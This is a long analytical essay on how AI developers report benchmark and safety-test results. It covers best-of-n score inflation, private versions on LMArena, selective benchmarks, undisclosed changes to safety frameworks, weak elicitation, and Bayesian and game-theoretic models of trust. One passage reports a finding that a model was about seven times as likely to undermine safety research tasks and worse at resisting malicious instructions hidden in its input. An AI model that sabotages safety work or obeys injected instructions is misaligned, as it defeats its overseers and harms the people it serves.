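A developer can inflate a score without misreporting anything by collecting several results and publishing the highest. The gain depends on how much the results vary by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide written at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions its makers could have asked. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model that scores 85% on 198 questions, this is about 2.5 percentage points.

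Suppose the developer has five independent results for this model and publishes the highest. On average, the highest of five draws from a bell curve is 1.16 standard errors above the mean, which makes the published score about 3 points too high. The results are independent only if each comes from a fresh set of 198 questions.

Developers usually rerun the same questions, which inflates the best score less than drawing new questions each time would. Miller divides the variance of a score into variance from which questions the test contains and variance from how the model happens to answer them, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls data noise and prediction noise. A rerun changes only the answers. If the questions happen to suit the model, they suit it equally well in every run, so picking the best run selects only for lucky answers.

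Suppose, as an invented example, that the model always solves 148 of the 198 questions, never solves ten, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Its average score is 168 out of 198, or 85%. Only the results on those 40 questions can change between runs, so the standard deviation is √(40 × 0.25), or 3.2 questions, which is 1.6 percentage points. Choosing the best of five runs therefore adds about 1.9 points.

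| Number of results to choose from | Average gain with fresh questions each time | Average gain with the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 3.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points | 3.0 points |

The figures in the right-hand column would be higher for a model that was unsure of more questions, or on a shorter test. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests and found that scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024, where each question is worth 3.3 points. A developer that publishes its best run on a test of that size can gain far more than 2 points.

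On these numbers, Epoch AI's comparison would usually have missed a developer that published the best of five runs, because a gap had to exceed about 4 to 6 points, depending on the model, to count as significant. The threshold was that high partly because Epoch AI's standard error included luck in the choice of questions, even though Epoch AI and the developers had used the same ones. A stricter test would allow only for luck in the answers. If that luck amounts to about 1.6 points, as in the example, Llama 4 Maverick's gap of 2.8 is roughly what you would expect from the largest of eight gaps. So the data give no reason to accuse any of these developers. They rule out gross inflation on this test, but not a habit of publishing the better runs.

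### Private versions on LMArena

A developer can gain more by choosing among different versions of a model, because some really are better at the test. Singh, Nan and colleagues studied this practice on Chatbot Arena in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Chatbot Arena is the LMArena leaderboard on which Meta had advertised a version of Llama 4 that it did not release. The study used data on two million anonymous contests and 243 models from 42 providers, from January 2024 to April 2025.

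LMArena let developers enter unreleased versions of their models under false names and publish a score only for the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues scraped about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

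The count shows that Meta had many scores to choose from, but not how much it gained by choosing, because those scores stayed private. Singh and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with models from Cohere, the company where many of them worked. They entered the same small model twice without telling LMArena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

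LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped. It is right that the 17-point difference was noise, since each score had a margin of about 20 points either way. But a developer that can enter a model repeatedly and keep the best score benefits from that noise. With margins of that size, the better of two identical entries would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high.

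LMArena's better argument was that the part of a model's score that came from luck fades after release, because people keep voting. The organisers estimated that a developer which tested 50 versions would have an unearned advantage of about 11 points after 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more arrived. They also objected to a simulation in the paper, which they said rested on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. The paper gives the simulated gain as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. By the arithmetic used above, the first result would require versions to differ with a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27. Neither figure comes from the private versions that developers tested, so 100 points is not a reliable estimate of what anyone gained.

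LMArena's estimate of 11 points covers only luck. A version that voters really prefer will keep its lead however many votes arrive. LMArena saw no harm in this, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if customers get the same model and it is better at more than pleasing voters. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that training for the leaderboard has narrower benefits. When they raised the share of LMArena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little elsewhere. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and is judged by a language model, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

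Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Cohere competes with the companies it criticised, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere. It nevertheless agreed that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. This precaution suggests that the effect is not always negligible.

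### Which benchmarks developers choose to show

Developers also choose which tests to mention. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded by hand every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 large developers released in 2025, and found 231. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular benchmark, the mathematics competition AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the fifteenth most popular appeared in 16%.

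When only one developer reports a benchmark, readers can't compare its score with one the rival reported. The developer may publish a score from its own test of the rival's model, but that raises the problem of test settings again. As a result, readers can often use launch posts to compare two companies' models on only a handful of tests.

The 63.2% figure is a share of benchmarks, not a rate of cherry-picking, and popular benchmarks account for many more of the published scores than obscure ones. Developers also have innocent reasons to use different benchmarks. The sample includes models that produce images, sound and video, which need different tests, and four of the 11 developers are Chinese. Tests also go out of date quickly, and 28% of the benchmarks were new that year. Measuring cherry-picking would require knowing which tests each developer ran but left out, and only the developers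 know that.

Other findings in the study bear more directly on how developers present their results. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI had created ten of these. They also described the same test differently. Only 53.7% of the announcements that used LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, presented it as one. Others listed it under headings such as reasoning, and xAI once put it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

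Criticism of a benchmark seems to have had little effect on its use. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions. More than 60% of the mentions of the benchmark in 2025 came after the report.

None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety. The companies may still have run safety tests, because Baack and colleagues left out model cards, where developers normally report them. But someone who reads only the launch posts, as most people do, sees hardly any safety measurements. The study covers a single year, and one person did the categorizing, although all three authors discussed it.

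### How much documentation is missing

*Evaluation Cards* found that most results for GPT-5 lacked basic test settings. It also applied the same check to a database of about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, counting each combination of model, benchmark and scoring method once. Of the 50,461 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For tests in which models act as agents, every result lacked a description of the plan and limits the testers had set.

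Across 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both developers and outsiders had reported results, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6%. The zero for developers may partly reflect how the database gathers results. Some records come straight from testing software, which logs its settings automatically, while a score copied from a launch post lacks them even if the developer gave them in another document. The check also requires very little. It does not cover the hardware or the random seed, so a result could pass and still be hard to reproduce.

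The database also shows that scores are seldom checked. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark. That party was usually not the developer. Developers were most often the only source for agent benchmarks, but even there the share was only 15.1% of pairs. For safety benchmarks it was 0.8%. This is better than one might expect, but developers mostly use tests other than public benchmarks about safety to make decisions about biological weapons or hacking.

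Where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 of 181 sets of results differed by more than 5%. This is compatible with Epoch AI's comparison, in which no gap reached 3 points, because Epoch AI looked at one simple test and the database mixes hundreds, many of them sensitive to the harness. *Evaluation Cards* also applies the 5% threshold to every benchmark without allowing for chance, so many of the disagreements on short tests may be noise. A disagreement also doesn't show which organisation was wrong.

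*Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over its past two editions. The average can fall because companies disclose less or because the graders cover different companies or ask harder questions, so the drop alone doesn't show that any particular developer became more secretive.

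*AI Transparency Atlas* graded the documents for 50 models by having several language models read them and agree on a score, for under $3 in total. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic disclosed about 80% of the material it looked for, and most other developers disclosed less than 60%. The documents lost the most marks for including too little about deception, hallucination and child safety. This method can check whether a section exists but not whether its statements are true.

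xAI's good result also shows how much depends on what an audit counts. xAI revised its safety framework four times between February 2025 and June 2026, and Zhu found no published account of what had changed in any of the revisions. A reader would have had to compare the old and new texts line by line.

### Changes to safety frameworks

Zhu's study, cited earlier as evidence that developers announce strengthened commitments more readily than weakened ones, also gives an overall rate of unannounced changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. The developers published a changelog or an announcement for eight of these revisions. For those eight, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the changelog or announcement would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction.

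The developer did not specifically disclose 64% of the 392 significant changes in those eight revisions. For about half of these, it mentioned the general subject, for example by writing that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive, but left readers to find the details. It did not mention the other half at all, which amounts to 30% of all the changes.

One of Zhu's examples comes from Google DeepMind, which announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. The earlier threshold for models that speed up AI research gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The new version referred only to historical rates, without the number or the dates.

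Anthropic has the best record of showing its edits, having published a marked-up copy for five of its seven revisions. It did not publish one for the largest, version 3.0, which removed the promise to pause. Anthropic explained that change at length, but readers could not identify 58 of the revision's 86 significant changes from its account, which did not mention 27 of those even in general terms. One removed a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

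Among changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. Including them lowers the share to just under half of all changes, though a new commitment to publish something may not make up for the loss of a commitment to stop.

The 64% also depends on the size of the unit counted. If a whole section of a framework counts as one unit, the rate falls to 49%. Zhu used two Claude models to check his coding, and they often disagreed with him about whether a developer had fully or only partly announced a change. They agreed with him much more closely about which changes the developer had not mentioned at all, so the 30% is more reliable. Nobody has measured the same thing for safety policies in other industries, and they may be no better.

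### Tests of dangerous abilities

The audits so far mostly measure whether readers can find and compare information. It matters more for safety whether developers' test results support their conclusions, but the audits of that question have much smaller samples.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) scored each chemical and biological test in the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for such reports that they had helped write. Two people usually scored each test separately, and all three researchers then settled disagreements. The companies had a chance to object.

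None of the three reports did well. In reporting its best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. Seven criteria went unmet in all three reports. None of the companies gave an example question, described its elicitation in full, or stated what results would have changed its conclusion. The last omission is the most serious, because if a company does not say in advance which score would count as dangerous, readers cannot tell whether its reassuring conclusion depended on the score.

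Two examples show how missing details can change the meaning of a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the rest. On one test, the experts had taken a harder version, so the comparison favors the model. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology, which suggests no progress. But OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. On a harder version, in which the model must select every correct choice, the test's makers measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1.

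The makers' advice to use the harder version came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. All three reports also came out before STREAM, so the companies were not ignoring an established standard. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies published too little to score, so three poor results from the leaders probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is.

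In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who kept the list of integrity incidents, judged the same three companies more harshly. He argued that their models' results often looked strong and that the companies did not explain why they considered the models safe. For example, o3 equalled or clearly beat the human experts on three of OpenAI's four biological tests, but OpenAI concluded, without explaining how, that the model was still below its danger threshold.

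He also thought that the companies' elicitation was often weak. Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for an older Claude model on a set of AI research tasks, but METR had previously got 0.51 from the same model on the same tasks. Anthropic said that the two scores were not directly comparable. Meta concluded from its own tests that a model had no dangerous hacking ability, but other researchers who tried harder raised its score on one set of tasks from 5% to 100%. He did not think the model was dangerous, but he objected that Meta's tests could not have shown that it wasn't.

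The most striking case came from Google DeepMind, which reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of whether a model could do AI research. It later recalculated the score to give the model several attempts at each task, and the result was about 0.72. Extra attempts alone can produce an increase this large. If a model succeeds on 15% of attempts and each attempt is independent, it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. The single-attempt score is more useful for assessing dangers that require the model to succeed the first time, but the higher score is more useful when someone can check the output and try again.

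Stein-Perlman said he hand-picked his examples because the companies published too little about their elicitation for a systematic study. The examples show that serious under-elicitation happens at leading companies, but not how often.

The most recent comparison is *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, published in July 2026 by Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Simula's researchers compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because Anthropic had used internal harnesses, very large computing budgets or settings that customers cannot select. OpenAI and Google did much the same, and Anthropic disclosed more than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about test questions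 that had leaked into training.

Simula was more critical of how Anthropic presented bad news. The UK's AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older models to undermine safety research tasks. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in its input and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported all of this, but under headings that sounded reassuring. Whether a heading is too reassuring is a matter of judgement, and a careful reader would have found the facts, though a hurried reader might have missed them. Simula found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and regarded the problem as common to the industry.

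Weak elicitation in safety tests makes models look less dangerous than they are, and launch scores tend to overstate their ability. Both errors favor the developer. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their models a single attempt at AI research tasks in safety tests in 2025. A year later, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra reported the model's highest score at any effort level.

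The pattern can arise without any intent to mislead. Companies put more people and time into results that sell a model, and testers have less reason to recheck a danger test when the model scores low. Google DeepMind did recheck, and the new figure made its model look nearly five times as capable of AI research as the figure it first published.

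## Theory: when a small error should lower trust in a larger promise

A faulty chart or a late document should lower a reader's trust less if a trustworthy developer would often have made the same mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, makes this relationship exact.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a developer is either careful, with 2% of its published statements wrong, or careless, with 6% wrong. A reader is 70% confident that it is careful, then checks one statement at random and finds it wrong. Among 1,000 statements from developers like this, 700 would come from careful ones and contain 14 errors, while 300 would come from careless ones and contain 18. Careful developers account for 14 of the 32 errors, so the reader's confidence should fall to 44%.

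People rarely learn of errors this way. More often, somebody on social media finds a mistake in a launch post, and everyone else hears about it without knowing how many other statements were right. They learn only that at least one statement was wrong, which is much weaker evidence.

| What the reader learns | Chance of this if careful | Chance of this if careless | Confidence that the developer is careful (70% before) |
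|---|---|---|---|
| One statement, picked at random, is wrong | 2% | 6% | 44% |
| At least one of 50 statements is wrong | 64% | 95% | 61% |
| At least one of 200 statements is wrong | 98% | nearly 100% | just under 70% |
| All 50 checked, none wrong | 36% | 5% | 95% |
| All 50 checked, one wrong | 37% | 14% | 86% |
| All 50 checked, two wrong | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| All 50 checked, three wrong | 6% | 23% | 38% |

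A full check that finds one error in 50 statements should raise the reader's confidence if careful developers average one error in 50 and careless ones average three. Each wrong statement divides the odds that the developer is careful by three, and each correct one raises them by about 4%, so about 26 correct statements make up for one error. Readers can therefore learn from the error rate, but they learn very little from hearing about a single error, because even a very careful company would get something wrong in a document as long as the Fable 5 system card.

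This conclusion does not depend much on the invented error rate for careless developers. Even if they got every statement wrong, a reader who learned that at least one of 50 statements was wrong would still be 60% confident that the developer was careful, because careful developers would make at least one error in 50 statements 64% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. The two faulty GPT-5 charts came from the same livestream and probably the same tired staff, so they should count as little more than one error.

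### Errors that all favour the developer

Careless errors should sometimes favor a developer and sometimes hurt it. Suppose that 50% of an unbiased developer's errors favor it, compared with 90% of a biased developer's. The chance that five errors would all be favorable is then 3% for the unbiased developer and 59% for the biased one, so five such errors are strong evidence of bias even if each is tiny. OpenAI's first edits to the GPT-6 Astra scores helped Astra on three of five tests. The chance of that split is 31% for the unbiased developer and 7% for the biased one, so the edits are slight evidence against bias.

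Critics may distort the count of errors that flatter a developer, since they have more reason to look for those than for unflattering ones. If they publicise every flattering error but only half of the unflattering ones, two-thirds of an unbiased developer's known errors will be flattering, and the chance that five known errors in a row will all be flattering rises from 3% to 13%.

### Claims that nobody can check

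Economists have studied what a listener should believe when the speaker knows more and has a stake in how the listener responds. The simplest case is cheap talk, in which a false statement carries no greater penalty than a true one and nobody can verify either. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a speaker who knows a fact and a listener who acts on what the speaker says, when their interests differ and the listener knows how. It shows that the speaker will reveal only which of several ranges the fact lies in, and that the message can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

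For example, suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Readers want to take precautions that match the true value, but the developer wants them to act as if the model were 10 points safer. Both mind large misses more than small ones. The developer can credibly say only "below 30" or "above 30", which readers take to mean about 15 and about 65. A developer whose model is at exactly 30 would like readers to believe 40, and since 40 is 25 points from both, it has no reason to prefer either message. Readers would not believe a more exact claim, such as 52, because a developer at 42 would make it too. The developer could credibly distinguish three ranges if it wanted only 5 extra points, but readers would learn nothing from its statements if it wanted 25 or more.

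A developer's assurance that it tried hard to elicit a model's capabilities is close to what game theorists call cheap talk, since the developer could easily say it whether or not it was true. Readers should discount the assurance even before anyone finds an error in a chart, because the developer benefits if they believe it. A chart error matters only if it changes what they believe about the developer's interests or habits.

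Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found small errors in the proof of Crawford and Sobel's main theorem, gave a counterexample and supplied a correct proof. The theorem was still right. Readers can confirm this by following the new proof, without judging how careful Crawford and Sobel were. Most safety claims offer no such check, so readers have to judge them by the developer's general reliability.

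Lying usually has drawbacks for the liar, however. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of lying that grows faster as the lie gets bigger. This cost could come from penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. In equilibrium, nearly everyone exaggerates, but readers expect this and discount the claims, so they are not fooled on average. A sender who told the plain truth would be worse off, because readers would discount that too. Senders near the top of the scale run out of room to exaggerate and all make the highest claim.

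Senders exaggerate less when the lying cost is higher. If everyone's losses grow with the square of the error, Kartik's equation implies that most claims will be too high by about b/k, where b is how far the sender wants to shift the reader's response and k is the weight of the lying cost. If b is 10 points, the exaggeration is about 5 points when k is 2 and about 1 point when k is 10.

Kartik's result suggests that developers will be most accurate where outsiders can catch them. The GPQA Diamond scores they reported fit this prediction, since they closely matched Epoch AI's. Outsiders can't rerun most tests of dangerous abilities, so a developer that distorts those results is less likely to be caught. Accurate benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that a developer reports its safety tests honestly, because a dishonest developer would also report accurately where it expected a check.

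The claim that readers are not fooled holds only if they know how much to subtract from a reported result. TNW's journalists, for example, at first took Astra's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 at face value.

### Small truths and a large lie

The sender in Crawford and Sobel's model speaks only once, whereas developers publish year after year and have a reputation to protect. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must repeatedly decide whether to trust a partner with unknown motives. The partner gains credibility by providing accurate and valuable information, and may eventually benefit from exploiting that credibility. In the model, an honest partner always tells the truth, while an opportunist tells the truth for a while and then lies when the stakes are high enough.

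A record of accuracy may thus be weak evidence that a developer is not a patient opportunist, since the developer with the most to gain from one large lie has the best reason to keep its charts accurate. Suppose the reader in the earlier example is 70% confident, this time that the developer is honest. If an opportunist would lie in 10% of its small statements, 20 verified truths raise the reader's confidence to 95%. But if an opportunist would tell the truth about everything small in order to be believed later, the same 20 truths leave it at 70%.

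An obvious error is weak evidence of long-term deceit. A company planning to mislead the public about a dangerous model would be foolish to damage its credibility with a chart bar that any viewer could see was the wrong height. The GPT-5 charts are therefore better evidence of haste than of deliberate deception. OpenAI's three explanations for withdrawing the Astra post are harder to dismiss in this way, because OpenAI could reasonably have expected nobody to check them.

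Sobel's opportunist also fears exposure, since a lie ends the benefits of being trusted. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the theory to speakers whose own information is unreliable. Listeners then can't tell a lie from an honest mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate them repeatedly without being fully found out. This version fits AI testing better, because benchmark scores vary by chance and experts disagree about what a safety test shows. A developer accused of misleading people can almost always say that it made a mistake, and often that will be true.

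The threat of a lost reputation deters developers from misleading people only if the truth comes out. Viewers exposed the errors in the GPT-5 charts within hours. But a half-hearted test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons might never come to light, or only after someone had misused the model.

### What silence means

Developers mislead by omission more often than by false statements, so it matters how readers should interpret missing information. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but can't lie, because buyers can count the apples later and enforce a guarantee.

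Suppose a seller who can withhold information but cannot lie says that a box holds at least six apples. If there were seven, he could have earned more by saying "at least seven", so buyers conclude that there are exactly six. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Any seller with at least one apple therefore does best to state the number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with many pieces of information about a product. Buyers assume that whatever he withholds is unfavourable, so he discloses everything.

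Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts, which makes them more like readers of a launch post. The salesman then reports his best results, and buyers assume that each of the rest is no better than the worst one he reported. Suppose a developer runs 40 benchmarks, its results are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and it publishes the best ten. These will average about 87, although the model's true average is 50. Readers who know that it ran 40 can correct for this. But developers do not usually publish the number of tests they ran, and Milgrom assumed that buyers could detect concealment. He mentioned that buyers might be unable to verify how much the salesman knows, but did not analyse that case.

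*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold even information that would not help a competitor. Smith sets out the paper's best-known explanation in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything, and an uninformed manager cannot prove that they know nothing, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed.

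A developer's silence about a safety test looks worse the more certain readers are that the developer ran it. Suppose the test is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and there is a 30% chance that the developer didn't run it. In equilibrium, a developer that did run the test publishes only scores above 35, and readers treat silence as a score of 35. About 45% of silent developers are hiding a bad result. If the chance that the developer didn't run the test is only 5%, readers treat silence as a score of 18, and 78% of silent developers are hiding a bad result.

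In April 2025, Google told reporters that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro but had not yet published the model card. That ruled out one innocent explanation for the missing card, that Google had nothing to report, but left others. Smith also describes models in which disclosure has a downside, for instance because it helps competitors. If publishing hurt the developer as much as losing 10 points, it would withhold any score below 20, and readers should treat silence as a 10. Some details of safety tests could also help people who want to build weapons. These theories also leave out the time it takes to write a document, which may fully explain Google's delay, since the card appeared two weeks later.

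OpenAI's decision not to publish a card for GPT-4.1 fits Dye's theory better, because readers did not know how much safety testing the company had done on a model it did not consider to be at the frontier. But a developer chooses whether to test, whereas Dye's manager is uninformed by chance and his company is average. A reader who worries about dangerous abilities should therefore be concerned to learn that a developer released a model without checking for them.

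These theories also predict that managers will disclose less bad news than they actually do. Smith notes that managers often disclose it, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming. The second motive would explain why Anthropic publishes changelogs that lower its own scores by a tenth of a point.

### Whether distrust should carry over from charts to safety

The calculation so far gives only the probability that a developer is careful with its published statements. To apply it to safety claims, a reader must also judge how much more reliable a careful developer's safety claims are than a careless one's. Suppose that careful developers' safety claims are reliable 90% of the time and careless developers' 60%. A reader who is 70% confident that the developer is careful should then put the probability that one of its safety claims is reliable at 81% (0.7 × 90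 + 0.3 × 60). After a full check finds three errors in 50, the reader's confidence that the developer is careful falls to 38%, and the probability that a safety claim is reliable falls to about 71%.

Trust falls by about 10 points, which is the fall in confidence (32 points) multiplied by the gap between the two kinds of developer (30 points, or 0.3). If the gap were 5 points, the same three errors would lower trust by less than 2 points. People who disagree about whether charts matter mostly disagree about the size of this gap, which nobody has measured.

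Shared causes, such as haste, make the gap larger. The same executives set the launch date for the marketing and safety staff, decide how much time to allow for review, and choose whether to delay when something looks wrong. A shared cause matters more in some episodes than in others, so errors close to the safety work should count for much more than errors in a slide. The people who drew the GPT-5 bar chart probably had no part in the model's biological tests. But someone with authority over Fable 5's release approved a safeguard that users could not see, and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the safety framework itself.

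Carelessness is also more dangerous in safety testing than in chart-making. Careless mistakes in a chart can go in either direction, as OpenAI's did, but careless elicitation usually makes a model look safer than it is. Even a reader who decides that a company is sloppy rather than dishonest therefore has reason to doubt its statement that a model is below a danger threshold.

Mostly different people prepare a company's slides and run its weapons tests, and the stakes differ. A company with little time for checking may sensibly spend it on the tests and release a slide unreviewed, in which case an error in the slide is almost no evidence about the tests. Redwood Research believed Anthropic did something like this when it took more care over the evidence on which its safety argument most depended. But higher stakes also increase the temptation to mislead. A dangerous test result could delay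 a valuable product, whereas a company loses very little by publishing a correct bar chart, and Sobel's opportunist saves his lie for when the stakes are high.

Another objection is that punishing developers for admitted errors may teach them to hide the next ones. The closest formal support is Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), in which an adviser who may be honest or biased advises the same decision maker twice. A biased adviser always pushes one way, so anyone who gives that advice looks more biased, even if events prove the advice right. An honest adviser who wants the decision maker to listen next time therefore has a reason to avoid giving that advice even when it is right. If the adviser cares enough about the future, the first round of advice conveys no information, even though the honest adviser and the decision maker want the same thing.

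In Morris's account, attention to reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps the decision maker identify them, and either benefit can outweigh the lost honesty. The theory applies to developers only by analogy, because a developer that admits an error has made one, while Morris's honest adviser has done nothing wrong. But the danger is similar if the public treats an admission as a sign of carelessness, because a careful developer would then look less hard for its own mistakes or keep quiet about those it found.

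Readers can reduce this danger by considering who found the error. Suppose that careful developers find and publish half of their own errors and careless developers a tenth. In the original example, careful developers would then report seven of their 14 errors and leave seven for others to find, while careless developers would report about two of their 18 and leave about 16. An error that the developer reports itself should therefore raise the reader's confidence that the developer is careful from 70% to 80%, while one that an outsider finds first should lower it to 30%. On these assumptions, Anthropic's replacement of the Sonnet 5 chart would count in its favour and OpenAI's misdrawn GPT-5 charts against it, even if the two companies made errors equally often. A developer could exploit this rule by admitting trivial errors and hiding serious ones, so an admission deserves more credit when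 the error was embarrassing and outsiders were unlikely to have found it.

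## Experiments and market studies: how errors and corrections affect trust

No published experiment seems to have measured how trust in an AI developer changes after the company makes or corrects an error, though researchers have tested whether open communication improves people's opinion of AI companies. The best evidence therefore comes from other settings, such as job interviews, games played for money and company accounts. Most of these studies measure how much trust people lose, which may differ from how much they ought to lose. Only the accounting research tests whether small errors predict large ones.

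Experiments on chatbots come closest to the subject, but their participants judge the software, not the company behind it. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), 162 people compared apologies from chatbots that had got a fact wrong, shown bias or hallucinated (made something up). They generally preferred apologies that explained the mistake to formulaic or sympathetic ones. About 17.5% of responses to the hallucination expressed a complete or future loss of trust, compared with 9.2% of responses to the factual error. People disagreed about how much the biased answer mattered, with 40% of responses describing it as minor and 19% as severe.

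A company stands to gain from publishing a flattering chart, whereas a chatbot gains nothing from inventing a fact. This difference matters because, in the studies of people and companies, suspicion about motive often damaged trust more than the error itself did.

### What people take from a distorted chart

A misdrawn chart can exaggerate, understate or reverse a difference. OpenAI's GPT-5 coding chart exaggerated a difference, and its deception chart reversed one. *How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?* (2015) tested four kinds of distorted chart on people recruited online: a shortened axis, quantities drawn as areas, a stretched line chart and an upside-down axis. According to a class commentary on the paper, stretching the line chart misled people most.

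*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) found that readers often can't correct for a shortened axis by reading the labels. People judged differences to be larger when the axis started above zero, even if they could report the plotted numbers accurately. Neither marking the break in the axis nor using a line chart instead of bars solved the problem. This weakens the defence of shortened axes in Anthropic's cost curves for Claude Opus 5, because readers are likely to overestimate the differences.

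Warnings and training help less than one might hope. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found that bar charts with shortened axes misled even PhD students in quantitative fields. These students resisted the effect slightly better than PhD students in the humanities, but only when neither group had received a warning about shortened axes. So a chart with a shortened axis in a launch post can probably mislead technical readers too.

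However, Long and Kay (2024) identified cases in which a shortened axis did not make people worse at judging the difference between two bars. Leiden University's *Misleading bar and pie charts* (2022) describes research by Winnifred Wijnker, who studies science communication, on how to correct readers' mistaken impressions. She found that misled readers do not necessarily stay misled.

These experiments measured what people understood from a chart, not what they thought of whoever drew it. Someone who glances at a faulty chart and misses the fault may get a false impression of the model without thinking any worse of the developer, while someone who notices it is less likely to believe the chart but may think much worse of the developer. A corrected chart is most useful to readers who missed the fault, but they have no reason to go back and look for it.

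### Apologising for a blunder and for a lie

An apology should lower trust by confirming that the person was at fault, but raise it by suggesting that they will do better. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested when each effect is stronger. They asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant, and showed them a filmed job interview. In the film, the recruiter told the candidate that her references had said she filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others that she had done it on purpose. The candidate then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

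In a pilot study with 71 other students, the accusation alone lowered the candidate's average integrity rating on a scale from 1 to 7. The rating fell from 5.3 to 3.5 after an accusation of ignorance and from 5.1 to 2.1 after an accusation of deliberate misreporting.

In a second experiment, 444 students watched the same interviews and then read an official ruling that the candidate was guilty or innocent. The table gives the average ratings from students in the first experiment, who never learned the truth, and from students in the second who learned that she was guilty.

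| Accusation | Her response | Integrity, truth unknown | Integrity, proved guilty | Willingness to hire, truth unknown | Willingness to hire, proved guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.21 |
| Ignorance | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 4.07 |
| Deliberate | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 4.45 | 2.82 |

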